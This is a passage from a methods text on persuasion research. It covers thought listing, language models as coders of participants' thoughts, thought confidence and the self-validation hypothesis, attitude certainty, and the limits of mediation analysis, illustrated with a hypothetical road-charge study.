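| Group | Self-rated thinking | Relevant thoughts listed | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undistracted, no feedback | 2.58 | 4.73 | 6.69 |
| Distracted, told they did well | 2.52 | 4.89 | 6.13 |
| Distracted, told they did badly | 2.12 | 4.31 | 5.59 |

The feedback changed how much distracted students believed they had thought, even though they received it after they had finished reading. Self-ratings therefore partly reflect what people infer about themselves. In a chatbot evaluation, people who enjoyed a conversation or felt clever during it might likewise overestimate how much they had thought.

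The number of relevant thoughts didn't differ reliably between the groups. Either the picture wasn't very distracting, or the count couldn't detect its effect. Undistracted students did better on the quiz than the two distracted groups combined, which suggests the distraction had some effect. But the quiz was unreliable (α = .52). Lindenberger also suggests that distracted students who were told they had done well may have tried harder to list thoughts afterwards.

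In the second experiment, all 174 students received feedback. Good feedback again raised self-rated thinking (2.60, compared with 2.02 after bad feedback). Distraction had no reliable effect on the quiz or the number of relevant thoughts. In both experiments, students also read a message against legal cannabis, and neither perceived nor actual thinking clearly made them more resistant to it. Because the distraction was so weak, we can't conclude much from this result about the effects of actual thinking.

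Self-ratings can still be informative. Barden and Petty found that how much people believed they had thought predicted their intentions to support new university policies, even when actual thinking was held constant. But such ratings should only supplement the listed thoughts and the quality effect when evaluating how a message persuaded people.

### Measuring thought during the message

When people think aloud, they say what they are thinking as they read and the researcher records it, so they don't have to remember their thoughts afterward. But talking slows people down, and uninvolved readers who have to keep talking may think about an article they would otherwise have skimmed. The method is therefore better suited to pilot studies than to comparisons between high and low involvement. In a pilot study, a few people's comments can reveal that nobody notices a planted flaw.

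Reading time is easy to record online, and recording it doesn't interrupt the reader. Chaiken's involved students spent longer reading, but people may also spend longer on a page because it confuses them or because something has distracted them. Researchers can reduce these problems by measuring each person's reading speed on an unrelated passage and deciding in advance how to handle long pauses. Even then, reading time can't show whether people were considering the bus figures or the professor's biography, or whether they agreed with what they read.

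Recordings of facial muscle activity can give some information about whether people agree with a message. In *Attitudes and Cognitive Response* (1979), Cacioppo and Petty attached electrodes to students' faces as they listened to messages. Muscles around the mouth became more active when students were considering a message, and activity in other facial muscles differed between messages they agreed with and messages they opposed. The recordings capture reactions too slight to see and don't rely on memory, but they require a laboratory and don't show what a person is reacting to, such as a professor or the figures she cites.

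### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of thoughts by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can do it. These tests have mostly used survey answers and chat messages, which, like listed thoughts, are short and informal.

The most useful benchmark for a model's coding is how well human coders agree with each other. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) had three language models and, separately, three research assistants recode messages from three published experiments. Each model coded every message five times, and the researchers used its most common answer. The average kappa was .750 between the models and the assistants, compared with .682 between the assistants and the original human coding. The models cost less than a fifth as much as the assistants.

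Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, used 15 categories to code 1,419 young Americans' answers about dating supporters of the other political party. The most advanced language models matched the researchers' codes better than two student assistants did, and improved further with 200 coded examples.

Instructions considerably improve how well a model codes text. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of .49 for a model that received coding instructions and a few examples, and .43 for one that received only the examples. When the model also reasoned step by step and its most common answer out of ten was used, kappa was .61 with instructions and .38 without them.

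Overall agreement can be high even when a model codes a rare category poorly. For one category in that study, the instructed model reached 93% agreement but a kappa of only .20. Combining repeated answers raised these figures to 97% and .49. This matters for persuasion research because thoughts about the source, which are among the best evidence of cue-based persuasion, may be rare. A model could miss most of them and still agree with human coders on nearly every thought.

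Agreement between models is also not enough to show that they code answers as people would. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three models to code students' survey answers. The median kappa for the more common codes was .88, which the paper treats as evidence of reliability but not of agreement with human coders. The models assigned identical sets of codes to only 59% of answers.

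*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared people and GPT-5 on a harder task, creating their own categories from 903 survey answers. Agreement was .68 among people and .76 among the model's repeated codings on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how similarly two coders group the same answers after allowing for chance. The model was at least as consistent as the people, but it could have repeated the same mistakes each time.

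Older models gave more mixed results. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on German survey answers and found that models without extra training weren't necessarily better than other automated methods. It also highlighted answers without real content, which are common because many people lack the time or motivation to write more. In thought listing, coding "nothing really" as unfavourable instead of neutral would lower the favourability index.

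These results support using a language model as a coder if people first code part of the material. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* describes a sound way to do this. Researchers hand-coded 1,500 texts for each task, used a third of them to develop the instructions for GPT-4o, and tested the final instructions on the rest. Without that separation, the instructions might fit the texts used to develop them and work less well on others.

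For the road charge study, two people could code a random sample of thoughts from every version of the article and settle their disagreements. The researcher would then give the model the same coding scheme and calculate kappa separately for favourability, target and origin. The model, like human judges, should code favourability without being told which version a participant read. Baranski and colleagues found that models misread shorthand that participants had invented, and that explaining it in the instructions helped.

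The researcher should also check that human and machine codes lead to the same conclusion about the experiment, as Baranski and colleagues did. Suppose a model tends to code statements repeated from an article as favourable, even when the reader didn't agree with them. If readers repeat more from the strong article than from the weak one, this error would exaggerate the effect of argument quality on their thoughts, even if overall kappa were high.

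## Measuring confidence in thoughts and attitudes

People tend to set aside thoughts they doubt, so researchers often ask them how confident they are in the thoughts they wrote down and how certain they are of their final attitude. Both ratings take only seconds to collect, but they are easily confused with each other and with judgments of probability.

### Three different questions

Suppose Ruth reads in the article on road charges that buses will be ten minutes faster. The evidence comes from a city that had just opened new bus lanes. She writes, "Ours won't speed up that much, because most of the gain there came from the new lanes." She puts the chance of a ten-minute gain at 20% and is very confident that her objection is right. She is much less certain of her attitude towards the charge as a whole, because she hasn't decided how much she cares about cleaner air.

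| Quantity | Question | Scale | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Likelihood of a consequence | How likely is it that the charge would make buses ten minutes faster? | 0% to 100% | 20% |
| Thought confidence | How confident are you that the thought in this box is valid? | 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely) | 8 |
| Attitude certainty: correctness | How certain are you that your opinion of the charge is the right one? | 1 (not at all) to 9 (very) | 4 |
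| Attitude certainty: clarity | How certain are you that you know what your opinion of the charge is? | 1 (not at all) to 9 (very) | 3 |

The two certainty questions follow a scale that Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer used in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023), which reports experiments on how people resist messages. They asked four questions about clarity and three about correctness, and combined the answers into one index. The seven answers were highly consistent (α = .93), but reporting the two parts separately is still worthwhile because a person can know exactly what she thinks and suspect that she is wrong.

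Researchers can measure thought confidence with a single rating for the whole list of thoughts or a separate rating for each thought. The single rating is quicker, but it can't show that a participant trusts her objection and doubts her favourable thought. Separate ratings also let researchers compare confidence in thoughts about the arguments with confidence in thoughts about the source.

Researchers can check some self-ratings against behaviour, for example by comparing how much people think they know about a topic with their score on a quiz. According to the research review *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), they can't check certainty this way because certainty is a person's own judgment about their attitude.

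### The self-validation hypothesis

In 2002, Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed the self-validation hypothesis, which holds that people rely on their thoughts about a message to the extent that they consider those thoughts valid. Under this hypothesis, greater confidence in one's thoughts makes a message more persuasive when those thoughts are favourable and less persuasive when they are unfavourable.

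Self-validation theory concerns how valid a thought seems to the person who has it, whether or not the thought is correct (Briñol, Petty and colleagues, *Self-Validation Theory*, 2023). If someone is sure of a mistaken objection, it should affect their attitude as much as a sound one would.

A regression can express the hypothesis:

Attitude = b₀ + b₁V + b₂C + b₃(V × C) + error

V is the thought favourability index, which runs from −1 to 1. C is the person's thought confidence, measured in standard deviations above or below the sample average. The V × C term lets the link between thoughts and attitudes vary with confidence, so the slope for thoughts is b₁ + b₃C. The hypothesis predicts that b₃ is positive.

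Suppose attitudes run from 0 to 100, and a study estimates b₀ = 50, b₁ = 20, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 8. The table gives the predicted attitudes of readers one standard deviation below and above average confidence.

| Thought favourability | Low confidence (C = −1) | High confidence (C = 1) | Effect of confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly favourable (V = 0.5) | 56 | 64 | +8 |
| Mostly unfavourable (V = −0.5) | 44 | 36 | −8 |

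If half the readers had favourable thoughts and half had unfavourable ones, confident and doubtful readers would have the same average attitude. A researcher who compared only those averages would wrongly conclude that confidence made no difference.

### The four original studies

In Petty, Briñol and Tormala's first study, students responded to a message, listed their thoughts and rated their confidence in them. The favourability of these thoughts predicted attitudes more strongly among the more confident students.

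This doesn't show that confidence itself strengthened the link between students' thoughts and their attitudes. Confident students may have known more about the topic or paid more attention, and either could have had the same effect.

In the first study, students may also have had favourable thoughts because they already agreed with the message. The second study addressed this by assigning students to think either favourable or unfavourable thoughts. Greater confidence in those thoughts went with more persuasion when they were favourable and less when they were unfavourable.

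The remaining two studies tested whether confidence causes thoughts to have more effect on attitudes, and when. To change confidence directly, Petty, Briñol and Tormala had students recall occasions on which they had felt either confident or doubtful. This method relies on people mistaking the feeling left over from the memory for confidence in whatever they are thinking about. Since the memory has nothing to do with the message, it gives them no new reason to accept or reject it. Induced confidence also strengthened the effect of students' thoughts on their attitudes, mainly when conditions encouraged a lot of thinking.

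Briñol and colleagues explain that elaboration should be necessary because a person needs a thought to validate, and then enough motivation and ability to consider whether that thought is any good. Karl skimmed the article and had almost no thoughts about it, so changing his confidence in them should have little effect. A finding that a confidence induction has no effect on uninvolved readers therefore fits the hypothesis. To keep the hypothesis testable, researchers have to decide beforehand which readers count as thinking enough, and check this with a measure other than the confidence effect.

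Later experiments changed confidence in other ways. Briñol and Petty had people nod or shake their heads while listening through headphones to arguments for campus identity cards. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. If nodding had only made people more agreeable, it should have helped the weak arguments too.

Briñol and colleagues describe how Javier Horcajo and colleagues used the same technique outside persuasion. Athletes at a gym recorded positive or negative statements about themselves, then nodded or shook their heads as they listened to the recording. Nodding led to better jumping and lifting than shaking did when the statements were positive, and to worse performance when they were negative.

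### Ease of retrieval and the replication record

Thoughts may also seem more valid when they come to mind easily. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who recalled only a few, which was easier, rated themselves as more assertive. Tormala, Petty and Briñol attributed this "ease-of-retrieval effect" to people's confidence in the thoughts they had retrieved.

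They later found another process. People who struggle to list many favourable thoughts are more likely to have unrequested unfavourable ones. Readers asked for ten reasons in favour of a road charge might like it less than readers asked for two, simply because more objections occurred to them.

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) meta-analyzed 582 ease-of-retrieval effects from 263 studies. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critical blog post from Replication Index, reports that the average effect was moderate, at about d = 0.4 even after correction for publication bias. The post also reports two failures to replicate the 1991 finding.

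David Yeager and colleagues failed to find the effect in a large representative sample of Americans. They replicated all the other experiments in the same project, so the sample or careless procedures are less likely to explain the failure. Groncki and colleagues then ran the first preregistered direct replication, with 661 participants, and also found no effect. In most of their experiments, retrieving more examples felt harder, as intended, but did not detectably change people's confidence or assertiveness ratings.

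These direct tests deserve more weight than the average from the meta-analysis, which draws on many small studies. A correction for publication bias can be wrong because it has to estimate what researchers left unpublished. The failures don't refute the self-validation hypothesis, since ease is only one way to change confidence. But a new study should not rely on varying the number of requested thoughts to make people confident or doubtful.

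The evidence for self-validation comes largely from the researchers who proposed it and their collaborators. Most of the later studies that Briñol and colleagues review change the thoughts, the confidence induction or the outcome, which makes it less likely that all the results depend on a quirk of one procedure. But when a study with new materials fails, researchers can easily blame the materials and leave the result unpublished.

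Testing the hypothesis also requires large samples, because it predicts an interaction. By the rule applied earlier to the razor experiment, a study with 100 people in four equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 1.1 standard deviations. Detecting one of 0.5 with the same probability would take about 500 people. A preregistered replication of the 2002 procedure with that many people, run by a team that did not help develop the theory, would be more informative than a small study with a new induction.

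### When readers learn the source after the message

An expert's name can persuade people by changing their confidence in thoughts they already had. Its effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they relied on the name instead of weighing the arguments, which is the obvious two-route interpretation. Suppose Ruth reads a strong article with no byline, has mostly favourable thoughts, and then learns that a professor of transport wrote it. She may become more confident that the information was sound, and therefore that her reaction was too. Her attitude becomes more favourable, even though she read every argument before she knew who had written them.

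If a reader had mostly objections to a weak article, learning that a professor wrote it should make her more confident in those objections, which would lower her agreement. Tormala, Briñol and Petty reported this kind of reversal, in which a credible source made weak arguments less persuasive. Neither a simple cue nor an extra argument for the article's position would normally have this effect.

The table shows what each explanation predicts when careful readers learn the name after the article.

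| What the name does | Agreement after strong arguments | Agreement after weak arguments | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a simple cue | Rises | Rises | Thought confidence stays the same. |
| Serves as an argument | Rises | Rises | The promised benefits seem more likely. |
| Validates thoughts | Rises | Falls | Thought confidence rises. |

The likelihood question can help separate two effects of a professor's name. The name may persuade Ruth that buses would be ten minutes faster, which changes her view of the evidence, or it may leave her estimate alone and make her more confident in what she had already concluded. Either change could raise her agreement with a strong article by the same amount.

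Information about the source can't affect the first reading of a message if it appears afterwards, so varying its timing can help separate validation from biased thinking. In 2007, Tormala, Briñol and Petty compared presenting it before and after the message among people who were thinking carefully. It affected how favourable people's thoughts were when it came before the message, and how confident they were in those thoughts when it came after.

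To separate these effects for the road charge, a researcher could randomly vary the strength of the article, the credibility of its author, and whether the name comes before or after the text:

1. Readers finish the article and can't go back to it.
2. They list their thoughts.
3. Those in the "after" condition now learn who wrote it, and the others see the name again.
4. Everyone rates the charge, then their confidence in each thought, and finally the likelihood of the promised benefits.

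Listing thoughts before the attitude scale is less risky here than usual because the question is about readers who are already thinking. The order is also necessary because learning the name before listing thoughts could have changed the thoughts themselves.

A null result with weak arguments would be ambiguous. The name might raise agreement by five points as a cue and lower it by five points by making readers more confident in their objections, leaving no overall effect. Researchers can detect this by examining the confidence ratings as well as the attitudes.

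When an expert's name makes readers more confident in their thoughts about the arguments, those thoughts still determine the direction of attitude change. It would therefore be misleading to call the persuasion cue-based just because the name had an effect.

### Why certainty does not identify the route

People tend to feel sure of attitudes they formed through a lot of thinking. But certainty doesn't by itself show that persuasion was argument-based, because people can become certain in many other ways.

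*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* describes an experiment in which Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker asked students for their opinion of a university policy, then told some that most students shared it and others that most didn't. Those who believed they were in the majority were more certain of their opinion. Majority opinion is a typical cue, and these students had received no new argument about the policy.

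In another experiment from the same review, Wu and Shaffer had some people choose between two peanut butters by tasting them and others by inspecting the packaging. The tasters were more confident in their choice, although the people with the packaging had more facts to reason about. Certainty can therefore come from direct experience as well as from careful reading.

Blankenship and colleagues changed people's certainty by giving them false feedback about their own thoughts. In their first experiment, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read the same three arguments against testing, but half expected the strongest arguments and half the weakest. After the students had listed their thoughts, a computer appeared to analyse the lists and gave everyone a score of 9 out of 10, either for supporting their own opinion or for refuting the message.

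Students who believed they had refuted the message were more certain of their attitudes if they also believed its arguments were strong. Believing the arguments were strong made less difference to students who thought they had only supported their own view. A second experiment, with 287 people and a different topic, had similar results. People evidently judge their attitudes partly by how well they think they defended them, and a false score can change that judgment after they have finished reading and thinking.

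Jamie Barden and Richard Petty found in 2008 that people can also become more certain of an attitude merely by believing they have thought hard about it. They used false feedback to change how much people believed they had thought while keeping actual thinking constant. People apparently reason that an opinion they considered carefully is probably right, a quick rule much like "experts are usually right".

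How much people believe they have thought about an issue may still affect what they do. Moreno and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Attitudes and attitude certainty guiding pro‐social behaviour* that people may naturally ask themselves how much they have thought about an issue before they act. Certainty can therefore help predict whether Ruth will vote for the road charge, even if it can't establish why she supports it.

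Greater certainty doesn't always make an attitude stronger. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments supporting an "amplification hypothesis", which holds that certainty magnifies the effects an attitude already tends to have. It makes a one-sided attitude harder to change but an ambivalent one easier to change. For example, someone who is certain that she has mixed feelings about road charges may be quite open to persuasion by the next article she reads.

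### Delayed follow-ups and counter-messages

Researchers often use certainty as a stand-in for attitude strength, meaning how well an attitude lasts, resists opposition and guides behaviour. They can test whether an attitude lasts by measuring it again later, and whether it resists opposition by presenting an opposing message.

| Test | What it measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty rating | How sure people feel now | Feedback, other people's agreement, or a mistaken belief about having thought hard |
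| Delayed follow-up | How much of the change lasts | Reminders, people who drop out, or forgetting who the source was |
| Counter-message | How much of the change survives opposition | Unequal starting attitudes, general stubbornness, or an unconvincing counter-message |

Certainty predicts an attitude's stability and resistance to some extent. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* cites work by John Bassili in which people who were more certain of their attitude towards a political candidate were more likely to report a similar attitude ten or more days later. But Bassili also argued that measures of how people perform a task, such as how quickly they state their opinion, indicate the strength of an attitude better than what people report about it. Lindenberger notes that Bassili's evidence tended to favour these performance measures for predicting stability and resistance.

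Persistence and resistance are also different properties. An attitude may last for months because nobody challenges it, then collapse at the first objection, so researchers who test only one property can't assume the other.

A delayed follow-up needs a control group that never saw the message, because opinions can drift for other reasons. Suppose one group thinks hard about the road charge article and another reads it while distracted. Immediately afterwards, both rate the charge 10 points higher than the control group does. Two weeks later, the first group is still 8 points above the control group and the second is 3 points above, so 80% of the change lasted in the first group and 30% in the second. These percentages become unreliable when the initial change is small, so the researcher should also report the differences in points.

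In the sleeper effect, readers may reject a strong article at first because they distrust whoever wrote it, then become more favourable as they forget who that was. If their scores are low right after reading and higher later, they may therefore have taken in the arguments the first time.

A counter-message is quicker because it can follow in the same session. It tests how able and willing people are to defend the views they hold after the first message. Lindenberger expected actual thinking to improve people's ability to produce counterarguments, and perceived thinking to increase their motivation to do so. The two cannabis experiments did not confirm this. In the second, perceived thinking had marginal effects on attitudes and intentions, opposite to those predicted. The distraction was weak, but researchers still can't assume that people who feel they have thought carefully will resist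 a counter-message.

For a fair comparison, the groups should have similar attitudes before the counter-message, because people who rate the charge 80 can drop further than people who rate it 55. The counter-message should also have changed some minds in a pretest, because every attitude will look resistant if the message is weak.

One study can include both tests if the follow-up rating comes before the counterarguments. Two weeks after reading the article, participants rate the road charge again, then read the case against it and give a final rating. If they read the counterarguments on the first day, the later rating would no longer measure how well the original change lasted on its own.

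## Testing whether thoughts carried the effect

When strong arguments persuade better than weak ones, persuasion researchers usually claim that the arguments changed people's thoughts, which in turn changed their attitudes. They support this claim with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through a measured intermediate variable, or mediator. Here, the treatment is the strong version of the message, and the mediator is the thought favourability index.

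### The two regressions

Let S be 1 for people who read the strong version and 0 for people who read the weak one, and let V be the thought favourability index. The researcher fits two regressions:

- V = a₀ + aS + error
- Attitude = b₀ + cS + bV + error

The coefficient a is how much the strong version raises the index. The coefficient b is the difference in attitude associated with a one-unit difference in the index among people who read the same version. Their product, a × b, is the indirect effect. The direct effect, c, is the part of the message's effect that the index doesn't account for. The indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect.

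Suppose the strong article on road charges raises attitudes by 0.50 points on a scale from −4 to +4. It also raises the index by 0.8, and each one-unit increase in the index is associated with a 0.5-point increase in attitude. The indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the direct effect is the remaining 0.10, so the researcher reports that thoughts carried 80% of the effect.

Suppose some readers already leaned towards road charges, and this gave them more favourable thoughts and, separately, more favourable attitudes. If that leaning accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 points of attitude associated with each unit of the index, a unit by itself adds only 0.2 points. The true indirect effect is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the direct effect is 0.34, and thoughts carried 32% of the total effect.

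A modest leaning is enough to do this. Suppose the index has a standard deviation of 0.5 among readers of the same version. Suppose also that a reader whose leaning is one standard deviation above average scores 0.25 higher on the index, and rates the charge 0.3 points higher for reasons unrelated to the thoughts. The leaning then inflates b by 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.5² = 0.3.

Researchers usually bootstrap a confidence interval for the indirect effect by recalculating a × b in thousands of random resamples of their participants. The interval accounts for chance but not for the prior leaning. With more participants, it would narrow around the wrong value, 0.40.

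### Why random assignment is not enough

The message was randomly assigned, so confounding doesn't bias the estimates of the total effect or a, but the thoughts were not randomly assigned. For example, an index of 0 is a cool response to the strong article, and many readers who responded that way probably disliked road charges beforehand. The same index is a warm response to the weak article, and many of those readers probably liked road charges beforehand. When the second regression compares readers of the two articles who have the same index, it is therefore partly comparing sceptics with supporters.

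Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define the indirect effect for a single person in terms of what would have happened:

Indirect effect = Y(s, V(1)) − Y(s, V(0))

Here V(1) and V(0) are the thoughts the person would have after reading the strong or the weak article, respectively, and Y is the resulting attitude when the article stays at version s. For Ruth, this means comparing her attitude after reading the strong article with the attitude she would have if she read the same article but had the thoughts the weak one would have prompted. Nobody can observe the second attitude, whichever article she reads.

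To estimate the average indirect effect from an ordinary experiment, researchers therefore have to assume something like sequential ignorability. This means that, among people who read the same version and share the same measured background, thoughts are as good as randomly assigned. Imai and colleagues also showed that without this assumption, when the mediator and the outcome each have two values, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero, so the experiment can't establish the direction of the effect.

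One of their examples is a persuasion study in which Brader and colleagues (2008) had people read a news story about immigration, varying its tone and whether the picture showed a Latino or a white man. A negative story with the Latino picture produced the most anxiety and the most opposition to immigration, and the researchers estimated an indirect effect through anxiety. But people who worry easily may also oppose immigration for other reasons, which could bias that estimate even though the stories were randomly assigned.

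The strong article may also change something besides the thoughts, such as trust in the author. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains that the estimated effect of a measured mediator includes the influence of any unmeasured mediators that correlate with it. If trust improves attitudes and correlates with favourable thoughts, the estimated effect of the thoughts will therefore include some of the effect of trust. Measuring trust only partly solves this problem because, as Imai and colleagues point out, researchers can easily adjust for confounders that existed before the treatment, but not for those that the treatment affected.

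### When the attitude comes first

The thoughts people list can also be justifications for an attitude they have already formed. Karl sees the professor's name and decides that the road charge is a good idea. When asked for his thoughts, he looks for a reason and writes, "Buses would be faster." If many readers do this, the professor's name will produce both more favourable attitudes and more favourable thoughts about the arguments, and a mediation analysis will show an indirect effect through those thoughts. Purely cue-based persuasion would then look as if it had worked through the arguments.

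The same explanation could apply to the résumé experiments. Some students may have taken Mr Whittaker's word first, and only then thought of the reasons to support the exam that appeared to carry the résumé's effect.

Running the analysis in reverse, with attitude as the mediator and thoughts as the outcome, doesn't show which one caused the other. Researchers sometimes prefer whichever direction gives the larger indirect effect, but both models reproduce the correlations between message, thoughts and attitude equally well, and each indirect effect is meaningful only if its model is correct.

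Fiedler, Schott and Meiser (2011), in *What mediation analysis can (not) do*, showed the problem by simulation. They generated the third variable in four ways, and significant mediation tests didn't allow them to tell the four apart. A list of thoughts about road charges could fit any of them:

- It could be a genuine mediator, if the thoughts changed the attitudes.
- It could be a spurious mediator, if the thoughts only went along with something else that did, such as trust in the author.
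- It could be a correlate of the outcome, if "good plan" is just another way of reporting an attitude.
- It could be a manipulation check, if "poor evidence" only records which version the person read.

A mediation analysis can therefore estimate how much a variable contributes if it is a mediator, but cannot establish that it is one. The warning had little effect on practice. Fiedler and Harris (2018), in *Unwarranted inferences from statistical mediation tests*, searched for mediation analyses published in 2015 and found that the vast majority considered neither another causal model nor another mediator. The title of a later review by Stuart, Schmid and colleagues (2021), *Assumptions Not Often Assessed or Satisfied in Published Mediation Analyses*, suggests that practice in psychology and psychiatry had not improved much.

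Even when people's thoughts did mediate the change in their attitudes, the result can be misleading if the listing task itself made them think. Without the task, they wouldn't have had the thoughts that changed their attitudes.

### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers can't rule out an unmeasured common cause, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. Imai and his collaborators measure that strength by ρ, the correlation between the errors in the two regressions. The ordinary analysis assumes that ρ is zero. A positive ρ means that people whose thoughts are more favourable than their article would predict also have more favourable attitudes for reasons other than those thoughts. The project page *Research on Identification of Causal Mechanisms via Causal Mediation Analysis* offers a free R package that does the calculation.

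The table applies the method to the road charge example, with a standard deviation of 1 for attitudes among readers of the same version.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect |
|---:|---:|
| −.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.40 |
| .10 | 0.24 |
| .15 | 0.16 |
| .25 | 0.00 |
| .40 | −0.28 |

The indirect effect falls to zero at ρ = .25, which is also the correlation between thoughts and attitudes among readers of the same version. If prior leaning is the only common cause, ρ is the product of its correlations with the two errors. A leaning that correlates .5 with each would therefore account for the whole indirect effect. Correlations of that size are quite plausible for a familiar policy, so an estimate of 0.40 in this study would be weak evidence that thoughts carried any of the effect.

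The analysis does not estimate ρ. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026), an extension that drops the assumption of normally distributed errors, still requires the analyst to choose the correlations, because the observed data don't identify them. It also notes that with non-normal errors, a correlation of zero does not guarantee sequential ignorability. This matters for thought indexes, which bunch at −1, 0 and 1 when people list only one or two thoughts.

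### Changing the order and measuring earlier attitudes

The easiest improvement is to randomise whether people list their thoughts or rate the plan first. This shows whether listing thoughts changes attitudes. It can also reveal justification, because if argument quality affects the thoughts more when the rating comes first, some people probably wrote thoughts to match their rating.

Similar results in both orders are less informative. They rule out justification only if people have no attitude until a researcher asks for one, and most people probably start evaluating a road charge while they are still reading about it. Karl, for example, had made up his mind by the time he read the byline. A small study could also easily miss a difference between the orders, because that difference is an interaction.

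Researchers can control for prior leaning more directly by measuring attitudes some days before the study and adding this earlier measure to both regressions. This assumes that the measure captures, with little error, everything that affects both thoughts and attitudes. If its reliability is .7, meaning that 30% of its variation is noise, adding it lowers the estimated indirect effect from 0.40 to about 0.25, which is still more than 50% above the true value of 0.16. The measure also leaves out anything else that readers brought with them, such as how much they knew about buses.

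### Assigning people's thoughts

Researchers can avoid the problem of prior leaning by randomly assigning the thoughts as well. In one of the self-validation studies, for example, students had to think either favourable or unfavourable thoughts. For the road charge, researchers could ask half the readers to list thoughts in favour of the plan and the other half to list thoughts against it.

Some people asked for favourable thoughts will also write objections, so the instruction influences thoughts without fully controlling them. The researcher can allow for this by dividing the instruction's effect on attitudes by its effect on the index. If the instruction to write favourable thoughts raises the index by 1.2 and attitudes by 0.24, each unit of the index adds 0.2 points to attitudes. This estimate describes only people whose thoughts followed the instruction. It also requires that the instruction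 pushed nobody's thoughts in the opposite direction and changed attitudes only through the thoughts. The last condition is doubtful, because a person told to write favourable thoughts about a plan may guess that the researcher wants a favourable rating too.

Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005) argued in *Establishing a causal chain* that experiments like this are often better than mediation analyses for studying psychological processes. One experiment shows that the message changes thoughts, and another shows that thoughts change attitudes. In the example, the effect through this chain is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

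Imai and colleagues object that both links can hold on average without the message working through the mediator. Suppose the readers are of two kinds, in equal numbers:

| Readers | Strong article raises the index by | Each unit of the index adds | Indirect effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Committed | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Undecided | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| Average of both | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The committed readers notice that the arguments are better but don't change their attitudes, while the undecided readers would change their attitudes to match their thoughts but don't notice the difference. Multiplying the averages of the two links gives 0.16, even though the thoughts prompted by the strong article changed no reader's attitude. With other numbers, the true average effect can even be negative when both average links are positive.

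Their alternative is the parallel design, which randomly divides one sample between two experiments. In the first, people read the strong or weak article and think freely. In the second, they read either article and also receive assigned thoughts. The first experiment gives the strong article's total effect, and the second gives its effect when thoughts are held constant. Subtracting the second effect from the first leaves the indirect effect. If these effects are 0.50 and 0.34 points, the indirect effect is 0.16. With the two kinds of reader in the table, the two effects would be equal, so the design would correctly give an indirect effect of zero.

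The parallel design needs two assumptions of its own. The first is consistency, which means that an assigned thought affects a person's attitude exactly as the same thought would have if it had occurred naturally. Without it, Imai and colleagues write, the second experiment provides no information about causal mechanisms. The second assumption is that, for every individual, the effect of thoughts on attitude doesn't depend on which article the person read. Researchers can check whether this holds on average, but individual differences may cancel out. In a population that Imai and colleagues constructed, the assumption holds on average, yet the design gives an indirect effect of zero when the true value is 1.

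I doubt that thoughts can fully satisfy the consistency assumption, because an objection a reader thinks of on her own is likely to feel more convincing than one she produces to fill in a form.

### Blocking thought

Researchers can also interfere with readers' thinking, as the distraction experiment did with flashing Xs. If the strong article is more persuasive than the weak one by 0.50 points among undistracted readers but only 0.10 among distracted ones, thinking was probably necessary for most of the effect of argument quality. This comparison doesn't depend on listed thoughts, so it can't be a product of readers listing justifications for opinions they had already formed. It does assume that the distraction didn't affect comprehension or mood.

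Blocking is more convincing when people don't notice it. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment by Knoch and colleagues in which people decided whether to accept fair or unfair shares of a sum of money while magnetic pulses altered activity in a region at the front of the brain. Everyone wore the same apparatus, and nobody knew whether it was stimulating them. Changing the activity affected decisions about unfair offers more than decisions about fair ones. Imai and colleagues warn that such an interaction doesn't necessarily mean the effect of fairness passes through that region. Likewise, distraction can show that the effect of argument quality depends on thinking, but not that it passes through the particular thoughts people listed.

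Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, propose implicit-mediation analysis instead of estimating a path through a measured mediator. Researchers add or remove parts of the treatment that should engage a particular mediator, and see how the outcome changes. Adding the new bus lanes to the road charge article is an example of this method, although the researcher still has to argue that the flaw affected readers' reasoning and not, say, how honest the author seemed.

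None of these designs is sufficient alone. Bullock, Green and Ha argue in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) that even experiments do not remove every threat to inferences about mediators. But assigning thoughts and blocking them have different side effects, so results that agree across both designs are more convincing than results from only one.

### Which claim the evidence supports

The table ranks claims from the least to the most demanding. The evidence in each row adds to the evidence above it.

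| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts differed between conditions. | Random assignment of the message, and coders who don't know which version people read | The thoughts may have had no influence on attitudes. |
| Thoughts went with attitudes. | A correlation among readers of the same version | Prior leaning, or thoughts that justify an attitude |
| The results are compatible with thoughts carrying the effect. | Both regressions, earlier attitudes, both orders of measurement and a sensitivity analysis | Unmeasured common causes, or attitudes that people formed while reading |
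| The effect depended on thinking. | A smaller quality effect when researchers block thinking but people still understand the message | Thinking may have mattered in some way that the listed thoughts don't capture. |
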